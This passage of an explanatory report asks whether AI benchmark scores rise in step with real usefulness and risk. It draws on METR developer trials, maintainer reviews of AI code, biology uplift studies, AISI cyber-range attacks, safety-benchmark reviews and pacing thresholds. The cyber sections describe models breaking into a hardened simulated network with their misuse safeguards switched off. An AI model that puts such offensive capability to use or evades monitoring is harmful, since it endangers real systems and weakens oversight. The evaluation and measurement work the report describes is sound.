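Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. As Cotra describes it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company already has.

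Small differences near the threshold have received more attention than the measurements justify. Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

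The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for AECI growth, and a modest change of scale could move the ratio by much more than 0.03. The threshold can still prompt closer scrutiny, but it is a poor choice for a strict legal or financial cutoff.

In a December 2026 essay, Kaplan replied to OpenAI's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss and considered what AI companies could use to pace development together. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit: loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training set-up or test format, and a limit could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

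| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of these four models but only the third-highest index score, so the two measures don't even rank the models in the same order. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further warning from Anthropic that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

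Each company measures loss on its own code, and oaoage reports that Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. Even the slopes may not be comparable, because a different test set can change the size of the unit as well as the zero point. The ratio of a company's recent slope to its earlier slope is a safer measure. Kaplan favours combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

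The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to choose an index and defend the claim that each point on it represents the same gain in capability. Epoch AI warns that adding new data can slightly change the ECI scores of old models, so a company's past growth rate could change too. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the set of benchmarks, but they would eventually saturate and make growth appear to slow.

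*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified capability level. This requires only a test that reliably places systems above or below a line, which an ordinal scale can do. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Compute has real units, but regulators would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have an incentive to relabel work that does. Halving that compute also might not halve the rate of progress, because companies could use the rest to find better methods.

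## Trials and field studies: do higher scores bring proportionally more useful work?

People who ask how fast AI is improving often want to know how much more work it can do. Researchers can separately measure a real outcome, such as the hours a programmer saves, and test whether it rises in proportion to the score. This is the strongest test of the proportionality assumption because the outcome has its own unit and needs no link function.

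Criterion validity is psychologists' term for agreement between a score and an outcome measured outside the test. AI researchers seldom check it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% measured technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluations, and only 15% did both. Testing whether equal score gains bring equal gains in the outcome requires data at three or more score levels, because a straight line fits any two points.

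### METR's trials with experienced developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 coding tasks from their own projects, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's account of a later trial (METR, 2026).

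Benchmark results did little to predict this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, had a time horizon of about one hour, which suggests that it could have done many of these tasks alone. But METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take professionals who are new to the code, while the developers in the trial already knew their projects well.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

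| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing other work also struggled to say how long a single task had taken.

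A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves three-quarters of the time on 40 of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 30%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 11%. Developers may withhold more tasks as models improve, so the measured saving could stay flat while the true saving grows.

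METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the data suggest recent models speed developers up substantially. That is probably right, but it rests more on what developers told METR and their reluctance to give up AI than on the recorded times. The average speed-up also depends on whose work it includes. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% in different contexts, compared with 6% overall.

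By late 2025, time horizons had risen to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Even two perfect trials could not have shown whether the time developers save increases in proportion to the horizon, to its logarithm, or to neither.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Technical workers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

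METR had expected a gap between speed and value, because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing by hand. Suppose someone spends 35 hours a week on ordinary work without AI, and 5 hours using AI to produce extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that would have taken 50 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 85 hours without AI, so the person is 2.1 times as fast. But if the extras are worth only 10 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth 45 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, or 1.1 times as much.

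Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from about 1 hour to 12 hours. If the respondents' estimates are right, the value multiplier grew by about half while the time horizon grew about twelvefold.

The answers to METR's survey are probably too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

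### Scoring the same code twice

Coding benchmarks may also overstate usefulness because most score code by running automatic tests, which check whether a program does what it should. A software project also needs documentation, readable code and tests that will catch future mistakes.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. About 38% of its attempts passed automatic tests written by the people who originally did the work. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

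The tasks were not unusually hard for AI. They took people 1.3 hours on average, and the model passed 38% of them, fairly close to its 50% on METR's one-hour benchmark tasks. Most of the difference came from what the reviewers required.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each attempt. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 failures. A person starting from nothing needed about 78 minutes. By these estimates, the passing attempts still needed work, but repairing even a failed attempt would on average take less time than starting from nothing. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they exclude time spent giving instructions or waiting.

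A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited results on it to show progress. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

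The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

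This gap in levels is well established for these models and projects. It is harder to tell whether useful work rose in proportion to the scores. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

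Accepted work can rise by fewer points than test scores and still be proportional to them. If maintainers accepted half of all passing changes at every level, a rise from 40% to 80% on the tests would become a rise from 20% to 40% in accepted work, and both figures would double. Proportionality fails if the share of passing changes that maintainers accept varies from model to model. METR's comments on successive Claude models suggest that this share did vary in the study, which covered 95 problems.

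| Model | Changes that passed the tests, out of 95 | Maintainers' verdicts compared with the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted, but also more with faults in their core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly any more accepted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality |

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but didn't produce much more acceptable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but wrote substantially worse code than the Claude models. With only 95 problems, chance could account for some of these differences.

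METR warns against taking the rejections as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check a specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. In METR's sample, however, maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

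### From software to other work

Even a score that perfectly reflected useful programming could mislead someone interested in other work. METR applied its time-horizon method to nine benchmarks in fields such as science, mathematics, robotics and computer use. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

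The pace of improvement differed much less. METR (2026) describes it as generally similar to the seven-month doubling time in its original work on software. If two horizons both double every seven months and one is 40 to 100 times longer, the shorter one lags by three to four years. The growth rate may therefore carry over to other work much better than the horizon itself. However, the comparison dates from 2025, and software horizons have grown faster since, so the lag may have changed.

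SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa doesn't know why. Prices may be a poor measure of hours, or the jobs may vary so much in other ways that length hardly affects a model's success.

This result makes it impossible to calculate a meaningful horizon in dollars, but it also means that the share of jobs solved within this collection is roughly proportional to the amount of paid work done. A model that solves 30% of the jobs at every price should earn about 30% of the money, and one that solves 60% should earn about twice as much.

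Real work is also messier than most benchmark tasks. Goals may be vague, circumstances may change midway, and some mistakes can't be undone. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks. This is a good reason not to apply a headline horizon from that period to an office job. But it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, and a success rate can be low and still rise quickly.

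Tests that imitate messy conditions can introduce new distortions. Some customer service tests, for example, use an AI in place of the customer. Caban describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers overstated AI agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Such tests may therefore underestimate how much an agent has improved when it progresses from moderate tasks to hard ones. Replacing one simulated customer with another also changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

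OpenAI designed GDPval to sample paid work more directly. Models receive assignments based on what professionals in many occupations produce, such as legal briefs. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. If the assignments were representative and each were weighted by the wages paid for that kind of work, the share a model did well would approximate a share of paid work.

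If experts prefer the model's work half the time, it doesn't follow that half of the profession's work has been automated, because someone still has to decide what the assignment should be and gather the material for it. The win rate also counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as one loss each. METR suspects that its findings about maintainers also apply to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval graded by an AI.

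### Tasks that require judgement

Skills that developers cannot train with automatic marking may lag behind the others. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, for example, Claude Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks chosen to require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

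Performance on such tasks has improved. METR rated models a year ago as "clearly below the bar" for designing tests and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. The ratings are also ordinal, so they can't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure.

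OpenAI has reported a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which are less difficult and easier to check. The gap may arise partly because the employees' tasks are harder and partly because they lack a clear marking scheme, but comparing averages cannot separate the two effects.

### Why output need not follow capability

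Even if a score measured capability perfectly, useful output could rise more slowly, because AI may speed up only part of a job. Suppose that part takes a fraction *f* of the working time and AI makes it *s* times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

| Speed-up of the part AI helps with | Whole job, if that part took 50% of the time | Whole job, if it took 90% |
|---|---|---|
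| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 4.71 |
| 16 times | 1.88 | 6.40 |
| Without limit | 2 | 10 |

If AI helps with tasks that take up half of a job's time, raising the speedup on those tasks from 4 times to 8 times makes the whole job only 11% faster. The same improvement makes the job 53% faster if those tasks take up nine-tenths of the time. A benchmark that covers only the assisted tasks doesn't measure their share of the job.

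Kwa applies similar reasoning to AI research. If coding once took half of researchers' time and each piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can at most double the output of useful code. A company that reports a larger increase has either sped up the other work too or written code that contributes less. Kwa says others at METR disagree with these assumptions. If code takes little effort to write, for example, researchers might run many more experiments and spend less time choosing between them, so the other work would limit them less. But one commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

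Checking can produce a different pattern. Suppose a task takes a person one hour by hand. With AI, it takes 20 minutes to write instructions and check the result, and the person does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. At a success rate *p*, the average time in minutes is

20 + 60(1 − *p*).

| AI's success rate | Average time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 minutes | 1.00 |
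| 20% | 68 minutes | 0.88 |
| 40% | 56 minutes | 1.07 |
| 60% | 44 minutes | 1.36 |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 1.88 |

Below a success rate of one-third, AI slows the person down. This could help explain METR's first trial, if the AI's code often passed as correct but failed the developers' own standards. Above one-third, time saved rises linearly with the score, by 12 minutes for every 20 percentage points. Measured in tasks per hour, however, each 20-point step adds more than the last, with gains of 0.19, 0.29 and 0.52.

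Kwa argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A stronger system working on longer tasks may need help half as often, but if each failure is more complicated and takes twice as long to fix, people spend as much time helping it as before.

### How much the trials can rule out

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that trials lag behind the models. One participant in the first trial wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that AI might have slowed them down at the time, but that this had become much harder to believe because the models had improved so much. The newest model in the study of maintainers was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with far stronger ones. Neither the 19% slowdown nor the rejection rate therefore describes today's tools. The trials are still evidence that a model can score respectably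 on a benchmark and yet bring little or no benefit in practice.

People also need time to learn new tools, and companies need time to reorganise work around them. In METR's survey, respondents with more experience of AI reported larger gains, although people who benefit more are also more likely to keep using it. If learning matters, a model's usefulness can grow for months after its release while its benchmark score stays the same. Trials run soon after release would then underestimate the model's eventual effect. But this would also count against proportionality, since the same score would correspond to different amounts of output at different times.

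Some benefits may appear only once AI passes a threshold. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. In the checking example, raising the success rate from 80% to 98% cuts the average time from 32 minutes to 21. If the person then trusts the AI enough to stop checking, most of the remaining 21 minutes are saved too, though some mistakes will get through. A long period of small gains in output would therefore be poor evidence that capability had stalled.

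Trials covering several generations of models could show which of these patterns is right. METR is considering short, intensive trials with higher pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop participants from withholding individual tasks but would put off even more of the people who rely on AI most. METR also warns that trials may become more expensive as models improve, because the tasks assigned to the group without AI will take so much longer.

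## From capability scores to the risk of serious harm

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves programmers by giving it to some of them and not to others. They can't run such a trial on a deadly epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and these harms are too rare for past cases to provide much data. So they have to start from what a model does in tests and infer how dangerous it is.

Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a 1% chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people is ten expected deaths a year. Expected deaths have a true zero and equal units, which gives "twice the risk" a clear meaning. A doubled score means a doubled risk only if expected harm is proportional to the score across the whole chain of events that links them.

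### What stands between a score and a harm

Suppose a model's score shows how well it does one step of a harmful project. The risk that people will misuse it also depends on:

- who tries, and how many of them there are
- what they could do without AI
- the other steps they have to complete
- the defences they have to get past

As a formula,

expected harm = attempts × *P*(the step AI helps with) × *P*(all other steps) × severity,

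where the other steps include getting past the defences.

If a person completes one step of a project 60% of the time without help, and the remaining steps together succeed 5% of the time, the whole project succeeds 3% of the time. With AI help, that step succeeds at the higher of 60% and the model's score, because the person uses whichever method works better. Raising the score from 20% to 50% therefore leaves the project's success rate at 3%. A score of 80% raises it to 4%, and a perfect score raises it only to 5%.

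The result depends on who uses the model. The next table adds a beginner, who completes the step unaided only 5% of the time, and a skilled person who tries both methods and can tell whether either has worked. The last column assumes that the person's failures and the model's are unrelated.

| Model's score | Skilled person, better method only | Beginner, better method only | Skilled person, both methods |
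|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 0.25% | 3% |
| 20% | 3% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 4% | 4% | 4.6% |

For the beginner, the chance of success is proportional to the score from 20% upwards. For the skilled person who tries both methods, every 10 points of score add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, so equal gains in score bring equal increases in risk, but doubling the score does not double the risk. For the skilled person who uses only one method, risk is not proportional to the score, and equal gains in score do not bring equal increases in risk. No choice of test questions could make a score proportional to the risk from all three people.

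The other links can also change while the score stays the same. If AI leads twice as many people to try, expected harm doubles even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If defenders use the same model to halve the chance that the remaining steps succeed, the overall chance of success at a score of 80% falls from 4% to 2%, which is lower than it was without AI.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) work through a similar chain for a milder harm, the cost of copyright claims. They started with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark. They estimated that 1% of queries are of the relevant kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average about $32,000. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of roughly $14,000 a year. With a million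 daily users, or much higher damages, the cost would be a hundred to a thousand times larger at the same failure rate. Yu and colleagues offer this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on figures the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Biology tests and laboratory trials

Researchers have compared test scores with human performance most directly in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by an organiser of a later laboratory trial. These questions test knowledge, but they don't test whether a beginner could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help.

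Two studies from early 2026 measured uplift, the change in what people achieve when they have AI help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written and computer-based problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on five practical tasks in a laboratory, with no human guidance. In both studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

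| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Written and computer problems | Practical laboratory tasks |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a problem | 8 weeks |
| Performance with AI ÷ without | 4.16 | About 1.4 on a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four written benchmarks that had expert scores. In the laboratory study, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both studies used leading models from about mid-2025, so most of the difference between their results must come from the kind of work and the way people used the models.

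So few people finished that the laboratory trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, with more people reaching each one. The estimate of 1.4, pooled across all five tasks, is compatible with anything from no effect to more than a doubling, but not with the fourfold gain on written problems. Anyone who assumed that the written result would carry over to the laboratory would have overestimated the uplift.

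Some of the shortfall came from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical part may have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

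Why participants failed matters for predicting the effect of newer models. If nearly all the failures had come from a lack of practical skill, better advice would barely help. But if a model had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the number of successes would have doubled to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at practical work. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with today's models, and a repeat could find much more uplift.

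Uplift can also grow without any change in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. Neither study covers experienced biologists, who need less help and could achieve more with it.

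Even with a precise measure of uplift, only opinion is available on how likely laboratory skill is to lead to actual harm. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, some of them experts in biosecurity and virology and the rest "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage would be in 2028, given various results from a repeat of the trial.

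| Novices who succeed with AI in the repeat | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These forecasts lie close to a straight line, with each 10 points of success adding 0.2 to 0.24 percentage points of risk. The line starts above zero risk, so ten times the success rate corresponds to only about four times the risk. That makes sense, because an outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or with experts who don't need AI.

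The forecasts are a poor basis for more exact conclusions. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The median respondent also expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the original trial, about five times the actual figure. After respondents learned the result, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

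### A jump from failure to success

Cybersecurity tests come closer to the harmful act, because a model can attack a simulated network from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from its hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no planted way in.

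OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve successes don't prove that a model will always succeed, since one with a 78% success rate would complete all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But the change from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

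Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on one set of attacks on real software and hardware, and on a second set that requires a complete attack, from planning to recovering from mistakes.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
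| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks | 27% | 59% |
| AISI's hardest range | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The newer model's success rate is about twice as high in some rows and more than four times as high in another. In the last row the ratio is undefined because the earlier score is zero. None of these ratios measures how much more dangerous GPT-6 Astra is.

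A gradual improvement in ability can produce a jump like the one on AISI's range. Suppose a model has to get past a single obstacle and has time to try 100 unrelated ideas in each run. If each idea has a 0.01% chance of working, the model succeeds in 1% of runs. If the chance is 1%, it succeeds in 63% of runs, and if the chance is 5%, in more than 99%. The runs on AISI's range were long enough for many attempts, with a median length of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

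The pass rate did not reflect progress before or after the jump. It stayed at zero while models were getting closer to passing, and both Astra models now have the same perfect score, although the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168. Counting completed steps can show more. On an easier range in April 2026, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

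The conditions of the December test limit what it implies about real attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
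- A set-up error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in most companies.
- The models had one narrow goal.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The test had no old equipment or careless users, which probably made the attack harder, and AISI notes that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test covers one of the steps between capability and serious harm.

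A sudden jump in a model's success against one network doesn't mean that the total risk jumped. Each network may require a different level of ability to break into, so the share of the world's networks that a model could break into can rise smoothly, even if success against each one comes suddenly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which they can do without knowing how that share rises with ability.

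### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks are meant to measure how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it or when a careless answer could hurt someone. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them against the methods engineers use to handle risk. They describe their counts as trends rather than exact measurements because people sorted the benchmarks by hand.

| Feature | Share of 210 benchmarks |
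|---|---|
| Cover only known risks with preset triggers | 81% |
| Rely mainly on a pass or fail rate | 79% |
| Test only single exchanges with the model | 68% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 7% |

Risk depends on how often a model fails and how much harm each failure does, but a pass rate measures only the first. Suppose one model fails on 4% of prompts, always with a mildly rude answer, and another fails on 1%, always with advice that could injure someone. If such advice is 100 times as harmful as rudeness, the second model's expected harm is 25 times as great, despite its better score. Even benchmark designers who grade severity from 1 to 5 seldom explain whether each step represents the same increase in harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users.

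Models can also differ in how many people are exposed to their failures. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the estimate uses assumed usage figures and an AI grader that agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. A teenager choosing between the two models would care about the failure rate, which is the same for both, while a public health official would care about the total harm.

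McGregor, Tashev and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that a benchmark will mislead the people who rely on it in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They studied 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can fail, along with 196 measures that make failure less likely or less serious. Their rating system, BenchRisk, scores each benchmark on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. All 26 had significant risks on at least one of these. The ratings have a proportionality problem too, since a benchmark with twice the rating isn't necessarily half as likely to mislead, but the list of failures and remedies is useful without assuming proportionality.

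An older criticism is that safety scores may mostly reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score derived from ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. The paper argued that safety research should aim at measures that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. The later BenchMIRT analysis likewise found that a test of social stereotypes mostly measured reasoning.

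Defenders of these benchmarks can reasonably reply that a model that understands questions better may make fewer harmful mistakes, and that this benefit is real even if it comes from general capability. Requiring safety scores to be unrelated to capability would exclude such improvements. But the correlation between safety scores and capability does weaken the claim that a developer's safety work caused the improvement. Supporting that claim requires comparing models of similar capability with and without that work.

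Risk can also rise while a safety score improves. If a model goes from refusing 90% of dangerous requests to refusing 95%, half as many get through. But if its answers have also become three times as useful to an attacker, the expected harm is 1.5 times as high.

### Why safety frameworks use thresholds

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer. A threshold can provide one even if risk isn't proportional to the score, because the score only has to rank models correctly by risk. The same is true of the limits proposed for pacing AI development.

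*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply this idea in their safety frameworks. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to complete those proxies. If it succeeds, the developer takes a set action, such as holding back the release. For future models, evaluators look for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones.

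Setting a threshold still requires linking at least one score to an amount of risk. Keeping it fixed also means assuming that the other factors connecting capability to harm stay much the same. For example, a model that scores just below the threshold becomes riskier if ten times as many people start using it.

Chance also matters when a model's true success rate is near the threshold. If a developer acts when a model scores at least 50% on 100 independent questions, a model whose true success rate is 55% will score below 50% about 13% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 44% would cut this to about 1%, but the developer would also act on more harmless models.

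The rest depends on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify them, and outside experts to check the justifications. They list three assumptions for existing models and seven for future ones. Three of the seven are the same as those for existing models, but are more uncertain when applied to future ones. The table gives a possible test for each distinct assumption.

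| Assumption | Possible test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Separate teams list threats and compare their lists | Threats that nobody thinks of |
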